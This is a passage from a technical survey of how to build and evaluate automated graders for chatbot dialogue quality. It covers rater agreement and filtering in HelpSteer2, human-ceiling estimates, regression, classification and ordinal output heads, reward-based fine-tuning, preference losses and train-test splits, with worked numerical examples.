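Developers can also keep all the ratings. The competition's sarcasm dataset has about 7,000 replies, each rated by four to six people, and systems had to predict what share of raters chose each level. The organisers scored each prediction by how much probability would have to move, and how far, to match the human shares. For the reply to Steve, a system that put all its probability on 2 would have to move 50% down one level and 25% up one level, a distance of 0.75. The best system's average distance was 0.75, compared with 1.17 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent pattern of ratings.

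Another task was to predict each rater's individual scores. The best system's predictions were off by 16% of the scale's range on average, compared with 24% for always predicting the most frequent score. The three best systems overall predicted individual raters' scores first and calculated the shares from those predictions. However, every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well this works for new raters. Storing the separate ratings is worthwhile even for developers who want a single label, because they can't recover the ratings from a mean later.

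### HelpSteer2, and what filtering does to agreement

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how researchers at the chip maker Nvidia collected and filtered ratings for training reward models. An earlier version of the dataset had one rater per reply, but early experiments convinced the researchers that agreement between raters was crucial for training, so they required at least three. About 1,000 people in the United States scored replies from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Each person rated two replies to the same prompt in a row, to make consistent scoring easier. If the first three scores for helpfulness differed by more than two points, two more people rated the reply, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most.

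The vendor that supplied the raters reviewed each annotation at least twice and removed those from people who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped a reply if its remaining helpfulness scores, or those of the other reply to the same prompt, differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the replies. The final dataset contains 21,362 replies and excludes about half of all annotations.

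The table shows agreement at three stages, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After clarification and quality checks | After dropping replies | Mean score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 |
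| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 |

The last step raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791 without anyone changing a score. The larger rise before it may have come from clearer guidelines bringing the raters closer together, but in the same stage the researchers kept only the three closest ratings and the vendor removed raters who disagreed. The figures do not separate these effects.

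Keeping only the closest scores can greatly raise measured agreement. Suppose five people score every item from 0 to 4 at random, and the developers keep the three closest scores. Two random scores match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. Among the three that remain, any two match about half the time and come within one point about 95% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa rises from 0 to about 0.8, although the scores contain no information. The HelpSteer2 raters were not guessing, and only about a fifth of the replies had five ratings, so the effect there must have been much smaller. Even so, agreement measured after filtering is weak evidence of how well people agree.

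Removing careless ratings may well help a grader learn. But dropping the replies people disagree about from a test set leaves the easier ones, so human agreement and the grader's accuracy both go up, even though the live conversations it will score include difficult replies. *ConSiDERS* recommends checking agreement for each item, since low agreement may indicate a more complex task.

HelpSteer2 also shows how a skew towards high scores affects agreement. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 because most modern chatbots write coherently, and its kappa was the lowest of the five at the first stage. When nearly every reply deserves a 3 or a 4, two raters will often match by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance, can be low even when raw agreement is high. For tasks where researchers do not expect such a skew, the checklist suggests reporting raw agreement too, to check whether the correction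 for chance has lowered the agreement figure.

### The human ceiling

No grader can match labels perfectly if the labels contain errors. The human ceiling is the best agreement a grader can be expected to reach, given how far human raters disagree. Researchers often estimate it as the agreement between two human raters, but Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that this estimate is usually too low.

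Uto starts from classical test theory, which treats each rating as a true score plus an error:

X = T + e

An item's true score T is the average rating it would get from all possible raters. The theory assumes errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score and to other raters' errors. The label Y is the average of two ratings, so its error is smaller than a single rating's. We write ρ₁ for the reliability of one rating and ρ_Y for the reliability of the label.

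Uto then imagines a grader that knows every true score. Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance of T and Y is simply the variance of T. The correlation between the grader and the label is therefore

Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)) = √ρ_Y

Quadratic weighted kappa is close to the correlation when the grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the labels, so its theoretical ceiling is √ρ_Y. If a grader makes errors as large as one human rater's, its correlation with the label is √(ρ₁ × ρ_Y), which Uto calls the human-like ceiling. The kappa between two human raters is at most about ρ₁.

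If true scores and a single rater's errors have equal variance, ρ₁ is 0.5 and the reliability of a two-person average is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Two people then agree with a kappa of about 0.50, the human-like ceiling is 0.58 and the theoretical ceiling is 0.82. These are almost exactly the averages Uto found on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. ASAP, a set of school essays, had more reliable scores.

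| Essay set | Two humans | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

BERT is an older, small language model that Uto fine-tuned on the essays. The stronger graders are published systems whose labels or data splits differed slightly from Uto's, so the comparison is approximate. On ELLIPSE, the stronger grader is far above the agreement between two people but still well below the theoretical ceiling. Treating 0.50 as the ceiling would lead to the wrong conclusion that there was nothing left to improve.

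Uto tested the theoretical ceiling on simulated essays scored from 0 to 10, where the true scores are known. With a fairly large rater error, the formula predicted 0.901, and a grader that knew the true scores reached 0.890. Real raters may break the formula's assumptions, for example by sharing a bias such as a preference for long replies. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so the real ceiling may be lower than the formula predicts. Uto also leaves very skewed scores and very coarse scales for later work, and dialogue ratings from 1 to 5 are often both.

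### Why a grader can agree with the label more than people agree with each other

The same thing happens with exact accuracy. Suppose a dialogue deserves a 4, and each rater has a 60% chance of giving it a 4, a 20% chance of giving it a 3 and a 20% chance of giving it a 5. The label is the median of three ratings, and the grader always answers 4.

| Comparison | Exact | Within one |
|---|---|---|
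| One rater with another | 44% | 92% |
| One rater with the median of three others | 52% | 96% |
| Grader with one rater | 60% | 100% |
| Grader with the median of three raters | 79% | 100% |

Two raters agree only if neither makes an error or their errors coincide. The grader makes no random errors of its own, and the median it is compared with removes many of the raters' errors. Comparing its exact accuracy of 79% with the human figure of 44% therefore exaggerates its advantage. The fair comparison is with the 52%, which measures how often a person's rating matches the same kind of label. That label must exclude the person's own rating, or the rating would be compared partly with itself.

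### What to publish

For each dimension they score, developers should publish the exact and within-one agreement between people next to the grader's figures. Ideally they would report both how often pairs of raters agree and how often one rater agrees with a label made from the others' ratings. Readers also need to know how many ratings each dialogue received, how those ratings were turned into a label, how averages were rounded and what share of dialogues was dropped.

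Agreement between human raters and agreement between the grader and humans must be measured on the same dialogues, because both depend on the mix of scores. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which people score answers 0 or 1. A second rater agrees with 90% of the first rater's 1s and 60% of the 0s. If 80% of the first scores are 1s, exact agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.50. If 90% are 1s, exact agreement rises to 87% and kappa falls to 0.41, although the raters judge as before. A grader can therefore seem better or worse than people who rated a different set of dialogues, even if it is equally good.

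## Choosing the model, its output and the training loss

A developer with a set of rated dialogues still has to choose a base model to process them, an output head to turn the model's internal representation into a score, and a loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. This takes effort, and some models now score text cheaply from written instructions alone, so developers should first check whether one of these is good enough.

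### Whether to train at all

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five ready-made judges in September and October 2026. Two were decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which take a text, a criterion and a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer without writing anything. The Decider has 27 billion parameters, about twice the limit in the 2025 dialogue challenge. The other three, from the cheaper tiers of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, were LLMs prompted to write a verdict and an explanation. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from benchmarks with human labels, and none saw any example ratings.

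Jev finished the job in 29 seconds for about six cents. The prompted judges cost 29 to 325 times as much and took 30 to 220 times as long. Accuracy differed far less. In 27 comparisons with a prompted judge, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four, and the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. All four comparisons in which Jev was worse used ordered scales, not yes-or-no criteria.

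The table shows exact accuracy, in percent, on the chat and dialogue data with ordered scales. FED contains single turns and whole conversations, and USR contains replies from two collections of casual conversation. The "one rater" column shows how often a rater matched the rounded average of the others. The last two columns give the average quadratic weighted kappa among the four judges (Jev and the three prompted judges), and between those judges and the human labels.

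| Data | Levels | Jev | Decider | Prompted judges | One rater | Kappa, judge with judge | Kappa, judge with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED, turns | 3 | 56 | 50 | 58–61 | 64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| FED, dialogues | 3 | 49 | 41 | 47–57 | 65 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | 5 | 49 | 63 | 39–55 | – | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 3 | 62 | 61 | 59–66 | 62 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 3 | 56 | 58 | 58–61 | 73 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

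The judges agreed with one another more than with people on all of these datasets, and they also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the prompted judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 96% of the 84 ordered-scale errors about which Jev was most confident. About 50% would have matched if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. A second opinion from another judge therefore helps little. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper prompted judges never gained more than 2.7 points over the best single judge.

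The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, although Rao and Callison-Burch proposed this only after looking at the errors. If they are right, a grader can learn those conventions only from ratings. The HelpSteer2 results fit this idea. Giving every reply the same score would have been right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three prompted judges. The Decider, whose training data included HelpSteer2 ratings, reached 63%. It may have learned the raters' conventions or seen some of the test labels.

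Some errors need only a small correction. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, 36% of human scores were 4 or 5, but at most 4% of the scores from Jev and from each prompted judge were that high. Jev's exact accuracy there was 13%. A developer with a few hundred ratings could fit a simple conversion from a strict judge's scores to human ones before trying anything more expensive. This conversion cannot help if the judge ranks the dialogues in the wrong order.

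### A single number or five classes

The simplest output head multiplies each number in the model's internal representation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The output is one real number, and the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (prediction − label)²

Some of Elizabeth and colleagues' entries in the 2025 challenge used such a regression head on a model called ModernBERT. With squared error, a prediction of 3.2 has a loss of 0.64 if the label is 4 and 3.24 if it is 5, so large misses affect training most. Squared error treats every step on the scale as equally large. It also pulls predictions toward the average when the right score is uncertain. If half the dialogues of some kind have a label of 1 and the other half a 5, and the grader can't tell them apart, the loss is lowest when it gives them all a 3.

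A classification head instead outputs five numbers and converts them into probabilities that sum to 1, one for each score. The loss, called cross-entropy, depends on the probability p that the grader gave to the correct score:

loss = −ln p

This head can represent a split between 1 and 5 by giving each a probability of 50%. But it doesn't use the order of the scores. Suppose the label is 4. One grader puts 40% on 4 and 60% on 5, and another puts 40% on 4 and 60% on 1. Both have a loss of 0.92, although the first grader's most likely score is one point off and the second's is three points off. The head also needs a separate set of weights for each score. With a representation of 4,000 numbers, that means 20,000 weights, and the weights for a rare score have few examples to learn from.

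### Ordered cut-points

A cumulative-link head combines a single number with ordered classes. The model gives each dialogue a latent score z, which can be any real number, and four cut-points divide the number line into five bands, one for each score. One can imagine a rater who perceives z with some random error and gives the score for the band where the result falls. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the probability of a score of k or lower is

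P(Y ≤ k) = σ(c_k − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

and c_k is the cut-point between k and k + 1. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each score. The table works this out for a latent score of 0.5 and cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Score | Upper cut-point | Probability of this score or lower | Probability of this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | σ(−3.5) = 0.029 | 0.029 |
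| 2 | −1 | σ(−1.5) = 0.182 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 1 | σ(0.5) = 0.622 | 0.440 |
| 4 | 3 | σ(2.5) = 0.924 | 0.302 |
| 5 | none | 1 | 0.076 |

The most likely score is 3, and the probability-weighted mean is 3.24. Whether the grader should report the most likely score or the mean depends on how its users will measure accuracy.

The loss is again −ln p, so it is 1.20 if the label is 4 and 3.53 if the label is 1. Training changes the weights that produce z and usually the cut-points too. The head builds in the order of the scores, because raising z moves probability up the scale one band at a time. With these cut-points, no value of z gives both 1 and 4 more than about 11%, so this head could not divide its probability between those two scores as the earlier grader did. It has 4,000 weights and four cut-points, compared with 20,000 weights in the classification head, and every example helps train the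 same 4,000 weights.

The bands can have different widths, which suits a scale with unequal steps. But if a band is too narrow, a grader that reports the most likely score will never give that band's score. For example, if the cut-points on either side of 3 are only 0.5 apart, the probability of a 3 never exceeds 12.4%, while the most likely of five scores always has a probability of at least 20%.

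The head also does badly on dialogues that split raters between high and low ratings. With the cut-points in the table, a latent score of 0 gives ratings of 1 and 5 a probability of less than 5% each, and no other score makes both likely. A developer who wants to predict disagreement would do better with five separate classes.

### A judge of how human a speaker sounds

Li and colleagues used ordered cut-points in their judge of spoken conversation, which scores a speaker on 18 dimensions of human-likeness. The raters were 36 graduate students in AI, who didn't know whether the speaker was a person or a machine. A score of 1 meant strongly machine-like, and 5 meant strongly human-like. A 3 meant either that the speaker leaned neither way or that the dialogue gave no evidence.

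Three experts who knew which speakers were human then reviewed the ratings and revised 29.44% of the labels, by about two points on average. The judge told humans from machines with 87.91% accuracy when trained on the original labels and 96.05% when trained on the revised ones. On recordings from outside sources, accuracy rose from 82.29% to 97.40%. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the revised labels are better. The revised labels are more useful for telling people from machines, but that would also be true if knowing who was human had influenced the experts' scores, so the improvement doesn't show that the new scores are closer to what a listener would give.

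The judge takes its representation of a recording from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio language model. It combines the average of the model's internal states over the whole input with the state at the last token. The ordinal layer turns the combined representation into 18 latent scores for the human-or-machine classifier. The cut-points for each dimension are evenly spaced, and one learned number sets the gap between them. The layer therefore preserves the order of the scores but cannot learn that some steps are larger than others.

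To test the ordinal layer, the researchers replaced it with a linear layer that treated the scores as unordered classes. Accuracy at telling humans from machines on the 430 test dialogues fell from 96.05% to 92.33%. The 96.05% figure seems slightly too high. The published accuracies are 95.07% on the 142 dialogues between people, 97.22% on the 144 with machines and 93.06% on the 144 with synthetic voices imitating people, which gives 95.1% overall. The ordinal layer's advantage is therefore probably closer to three points than four.

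Tuning made at least as much difference as the choice of output layer. With untuned settings, the ordinal layer averaged 91.12% over five runs. The researchers then ran 120,000 trials to find the settings that best distinguished people from machines. When settings matter this much, a difference of three or four points is weak evidence that the ordinal layer is better, though it may well be. The comparison also doesn't show which layer predicts the ratings themselves more accurately.

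Li and colleagues report exact accuracy, within-one accuracy and grouped accuracy for the ratings. Grouped accuracy merges 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. They also had experts rate 64 dialogues from each of three outside datasets. The table gives all results in percent.

| Data | Exact | Grouped | Within one | Human or machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own recordings | 70.56 | 84.08 | 84.70 | 96.05 |
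| CosyVoice2, synthetic voices of children and older adults | 64.50 | 75.69 | 80.30 | 98.44 |
| Fisher, noisy telephone calls | 64.76 | 73.96 | 77.52 | 98.44 |
| MultiDialog, clean recordings of native speakers | 65.62 | 75.61 | 78.47 | 95.31 |

On the outside data, exact accuracy fell by five or six points and within-one accuracy by four to seven, while accuracy at telling human from machine hardly changed. A judge can therefore still make the right final decision while the 18 scores that explain it become less reliable.

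The judge's exact accuracy on its own data is almost the same as ESC-RANK's 71%, but its within-one accuracy is 14 points lower. About half of its misses were by two points or more, while nearly all of ESC-RANK's were by one. The judge's grouped accuracy is only 0.6 points below its within-one accuracy. Every score that is correct after grouping is also within one point, so only 0.6% of scores were a 3 in place of a 2 or 4, or the reverse. Most of the judge's misses were between the two scores at the same end of the scale or were off by at least two points.

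Exact accuracy also varied widely among the 18 dimensions. It was 94% for switching between languages and 93% for metaphor, but 54% for intonation. Few short conversations contain a change of language or a metaphor, and the instructions called for a 3 when a dimension did not come up, so a judge that nearly always answered 3 might have done as well on those two. The published percentages for single dimensions are also whole multiples of 1/208, which fits the 208 validation dialogues but not the 430 test dialogues. The figures may therefore come from data that had already guided development.

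### The score as a written token

A language model can also write its score as text. The developer fine-tunes it on dialogues, each followed by the correct score, and the loss is the cross-entropy of that score over the model's whole vocabulary. Like the classification head's loss, this loss ignores the order of the scores. But the model needs no new head and may already have learned from ordinary text that 4 lies between 3 and 5.

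The developer can take the most likely score, draw one at random according to the probabilities, or calculate the mean. Suppose a model gives one reply a 45% probability of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 15% of a 5, and another reply 45% of a 3, 40% of a 2 and 15% of a 1. The most likely score is 3 for both replies, but the means are 3.7 and 2.3.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, randomly sampled ten scores per reply from prompted judges. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Ties were also frequent. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters gave a higher score to the reply that GPT-4 preferred in 50% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in another 42%.

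The table compares the written score, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the probability-weighted mean and with a probe, a small model trained on the judge's internal states. Correlation is Pearson's coefficient between the scores and ratings by people or GPT-4, averaged over seven sets of ratings. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the written scores broken at random.

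| Judge | Correlation: written | Correlation: mean | Correlation: probe | Pair accuracy: written | Pair accuracy: mean | Pair accuracy: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.47 | 74% | 80% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.60 | – | 76% | 80% | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.63 | 0.64 | – | 78% | 82% | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.36 | failed | 0.39–0.40 | 66% | failed | 73% |

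For the first three judges, the mean improved the choice between two replies by four to six points but left the correlation with ratings almost unchanged. This makes sense if the mean mainly breaks ties. With Qwen3, the mean did much worse than the written score, and Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, didn't answer with only a number as instructed. A developer should therefore check the probabilities on rated examples before using the mean.

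The prompt's format can affect those probabilities. Qwen3 normally reasons before it answers, so Sun and colleagues insert an empty reasoning block into its prompt to keep the model in its usual state when they read its score.

### Reading the score from hidden states

Sun and colleagues trained the Alibaba grader on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. They give the model a dialogue and a scoring guide twice, ending the prompt first with a high score and then with a low one, and subtract the second hidden state from the first. This should cancel out most of what the hidden states encode about the dialogue's topic and wording, which are the same in both prompts.

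The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the expert score from this difference. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and there were only 700 rated sessions, so ordinary regression could easily fit chance patterns in the data. They used partial least squares, which first finds a few directions, in this case five, in which the hidden states vary together with the scores. When they instead chose the directions by how much the hidden states varied, regardless of the scores, agreement with the experts fell from 0.80 to 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha.

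The mix of scores in the training data mattered almost as much. Most sessions had middling scores, and a regression trained on them without resampling predicted too close to the middle. Sampling sessions with extreme scores more often and those with middling scores less often raised alpha from 0.62 to 0.80. The gain might be smaller under exact accuracy, which depends more on getting the common scores right.

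Sun and colleagues argue that reading a score from hidden states works better than having the model write one. With Qwen2.5-14B as the base model, their regression on hidden states reached an alpha of 0.69. The same model reached 0.57 when prompted for a score alone and 0.25 when prompted to give its reasons first. M-Prometheus, a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned from this model, reached 0.49. But only the regression was trained on the experts' ratings, so its advantage may come from the ratings as much as from the hidden states. A fairer test would fine-tune the same model on the same 700 sessions to write scores.

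A practical advantage of the method is that it can be moved to a newer model without new ratings. When the researchers switched from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-14B, they only had to refit the regression, and alpha rose from 0.69 to 0.80. The method requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell a model through an online interface may not provide. It may also miss qualities that take explicit reasoning to judge. On HelpSteer2, M-Prometheus scored 0.52 on coherence, compared with 0.47 for the regression on the same base model, although the regression was ahead on the other three attributes tested.

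For Phi-4 and Qwen3, the probes of Girrbach and colleagues correlated less strongly with ratings than written scores did, although they were good at choosing the better of two replies. The researchers trained the probes to separate good replies from bad ones, which probably pushed their outputs towards the two extremes. A developer who wants scores from 1 to 5 should train the probe on that scale.

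### Rewarding a model for near misses

In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a spoken-dialogue grader that reasons in writing before giving a score from 1 to 5. Most of the training labels followed from how the replies were made. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user, and speech software voiced them. A reply with the wrong content got a 1, one with the right content but the wrong voice or tone got a 3, and one with both right got a 5. Five experts then checked and adjusted the results.

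The researchers started from a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and trained it by reinforcement learning. For each dialogue, the model writes several answers, each with its reasoning and a score p. An answer earns a reward that depends on the distance from the label g:

reward = 10 × e^(−(p − g)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is a fixed number that sets how quickly the reward falls. With σ = 1, an exact match earns 10, a one-point miss 6.1 and a two-point miss 1.4. Training then takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the answers for the same dialogue, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the label is 5 and four answers give scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3, their results are 0.88, 0.88, −0.22 and −1.55. The model becomes more likely to write the first two answers, slightly less likely to write the third and much less likely to write the fourth. If only exact matches earned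 a reward, the 4 and the 3 would count as equally bad.

Ji and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write the correct score directly. They tried fine-tuning both with LoRA and by updating all parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent on two parts of their constructed test set and on 120 recorded conversations between people and two speech systems. In the "implicit" part, the right tone depends on cues such as the user sounding upset.

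| Grader | Content | Implicit | Real dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, prompted | 75.1 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-audio, prompted | 69.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 37.4 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA | 63.8 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| WavReward without reasoning | 84.2 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| WavReward with a reward only for exact matches | 88.6 | 66.6 | 70.8 |
| WavReward | 90.8 | 74.3 | 80.8 |

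Both supervised versions did worse on content than the prompted model, despite training on thousands of similar dialogues. Full fine-tuning did worst. Ji and colleagues suggest that it moved the model too far from what it had already learned, since their reinforcement learning penalizes such drift and the supervised training did not. They may be right, but when a model gets worse on the kind of data it was trained on, the training settings are often badly chosen, and both supervised versions ran for the same number of steps. The result is weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning in general, which worked well for ESC-RANK.

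Reasoning seems to matter most on the real dialogues. Without it, WavReward scored 59.1%, a lead over LoRA of only three dialogues out of 120. The graded reward added ten points, or 12 dialogues, over a reward for exact matches alone. These differences are imprecise because there are so few dialogues. Written reasoning also makes each score slower and more expensive to produce, which matters if the grader has to score every conversation with a live product.

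### Learning from preferences

Developers who have people's choices between two replies can train on those instead of ratings. The usual pairwise loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B)

where people preferred reply A, and r_A and r_B are the grader's scores. If A is ahead by one point the loss is 0.31, and if it is behind by one point the loss is 1.31.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared this loss with squared error on the same prompts and replies. The HelpSteer2 raters had scored both replies to a prompt, then chosen the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The scores and choices don't contain quite the same information, since raters consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

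Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ratings and on preferences, then tested the results on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two replies. Regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%. The basic pairwise loss reached 91.5%, and 92.7% when it was multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. They conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as the training uses all the information in them. They tested only a 70-billion-parameter model, and a smaller one might behave differently.

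Training first on ratings and then on weighted preferences worked best, reaching 93.7% on RewardBench. Exaggerating the change made by the second stage raised this to 94.1%. But RewardBench tests only which reply scores higher. The regression model's scores mostly stayed within the raters' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best combined model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, so a developer would need ratings to convert them to the raters' scale before measuring exact or within-one accuracy.

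## Splitting the data and testing on systems the grader has not seen

Developers estimate a grader's accuracy on dialogues that they kept out of its training. If they pick these test dialogues at random, the training data will include the same chatbots, scenarios and raters, and the grader will score higher on the test than it would with new ones.

ESC-RANK's data shows how large the overlap can be. Its English dialogues came from 14 chatbots, each of which talked to the same 331 simulated seekers. The training set contained 70% of the dialogues, or about 232 from each chatbot. Each test dialogue also had 13 counterparts with the same seeker but a different chatbot, and on average nine of these were in the training set. The chance that a test dialogue had no counterpart in the training set is less than one in a million.

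If the same chatbots appear in the training and test data, a grader can score well just by recognising them, because chatbots have recognisable styles and people tend to give the same chatbot similar scores. Suppose raters give chatbot A a 1 on 70% of its dialogues and a 2 on the rest, and give chatbot B a 3 on 70% and a 4 on the rest. A grader that can only tell A from B can predict 1 for every A dialogue and 3 for every B dialogue. Its exact accuracy will be 70% and its within-one accuracy 100%, even though it hasn't assessed the individual conversations. If a new chatbot writes in A's style but usually earns a 4, the grader will predict 1 and be wrong nearly every time. A simple check is to compare the grader's accuracy with that of a baseline that gives each test dialogue its chatbot's most common training score.

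### What each split can show

| What is new in the test | Claim the result supports |
|---|---|
| Only the dialogues | The grader can score more dialogues from the same study |
| Scenarios | It can score the same chatbots on new problems |
| Chatbots | It can score a chatbot that appears after its training |
| Raters | Its scores fit people whose habits it has not learned |
| Domain | It can score another kind of conversation, such as tutoring instead of emotional support |

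However the data is split, all turns and ratings from one dialogue should go in the same set. Otherwise the grader may be trained on the first half of a conversation and tested on the second.

ESC-RANK was meant for the case in the third row, but Zhao and colleagues split their data randomly 7:1:2, which supports only the case in the first. A test on both new chatbots and new scenarios would be stricter still, but it would leave some dialogues unused. If the researchers had held out three of the 14 English chatbots and 66 of the 331 seekers, they would have had 198 dialogues for testing and 2,915 for training. They could not have used the other 1,521 for either, because each would have paired a held-out chatbot with a training seeker or the reverse.

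In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a trained judge loses on new questions and on answers from new models. The judges picked the correct one of two answers to a competition-style maths problem, rather than scoring dialogues. A verdict counted only if the judge picked the correct answer in both orders. The answers came from an older group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a judge with 24 billion parameters. Every test used new answers, even when the question had appeared in training.

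| Test | No training | Trained on older models' answers | Trained on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, older models | 41.0 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| New questions, older models | 40.8 | 68.6 | 66.3 |
| New questions, newer models | 38.0 | 65.4 | 69.7 |

The judge trained on older answers scored eight points lower on new questions than on known ones. The untrained model scored about the same on both sets, so having seen the known questions in training gave the judge an unfair advantage. It may have learned the solutions. If so, the effect would be smaller in dialogue, where a scenario has no single right reply.

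The judge's accuracy fell another three points on answers from newer models, but the untrained model's fell nearly as much, so the newer answers may just be harder to judge. A judge trained on newer answers scored four points higher on the same test, which is a better estimate of how much accuracy the old judge lost because the models were unfamiliar. In their text, Singh and colleagues present further training of the old judge as a balanced alternative to starting again, but in their full results it raised accuracy only from 65.4% to 66.1%.

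### A challenge with newer chatbots in the test

The 2025 dialogue challenge tested graders on chatbots newer than those in the development data. The 185 development dialogues date from early 2023 and early 2024 and include chatbots as old as GPT-3. The 120 test dialogues date from late 2024 and involve six chatbots, some of them new to the challenge. Only six people took part in the test conversations. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* that undergraduates talked to a chatbot for about 15 turns, then filled in a survey about it. Elizabeth and colleagues, who entered the challenge, understood instead that the scores came from crowd workers or lab members.

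The survey covered ten dimensions, including empathy, trust, curiosity and overall quality. Each dialogue had only one rater, so nobody can tell how closely raters would have agreed. Only 54 of the 185 development dialogues had scores on all ten dimensions, and only 58 had an overall score.

Elizabeth and colleagues trained on half of the development dialogues and used the other half for validation. Because this left so little training data, they added 125 dialogues from FED and 119 from ConTurE, a collection from an earlier challenge. Several people had rated each of these, so the researchers averaged the ratings. They then matched each quality to the nearest one in the challenge, such as "inquisitive" to curiosity and, less obviously, "error recovery" to skill. To convert a score p from a scale running from A to B to a scale running from C to D, they used

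q = (p − A)(D − C) / (B − A) + C

and rounded the result. An average of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2 becomes 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

They built a regression grader on the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT and a nine-class classifier on a smaller text encoder. They also prompted three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and for each dimension they kept the combination of model, prompt and part of the dialogue that did best in validation. A fourth entry combined the regression grader and the prompted models. The organisers' baseline was a prompted model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives rank correlations with the human scores, first in validation and then in the test.

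| Dimension | Regression | Classifier | Prompted | Baseline, test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.35 / −0.17 | 0.30 / −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Trust | −0.02 / 0.20 | −0.07 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Skill | −0.09 / 0.07 | −0.06 / −0.02 | 0.33 / −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Talent | 0.41 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Capability | −0.21 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.07 |
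| Relevance | 0.79 / −0.10 | 0.71 / −0.28 | 0.19 / 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Non-repetition | 0.75 / 0.14 | 0.68 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Proactivity | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.01 / −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.49 / −0.17 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Average, ignoring signs | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.17 |

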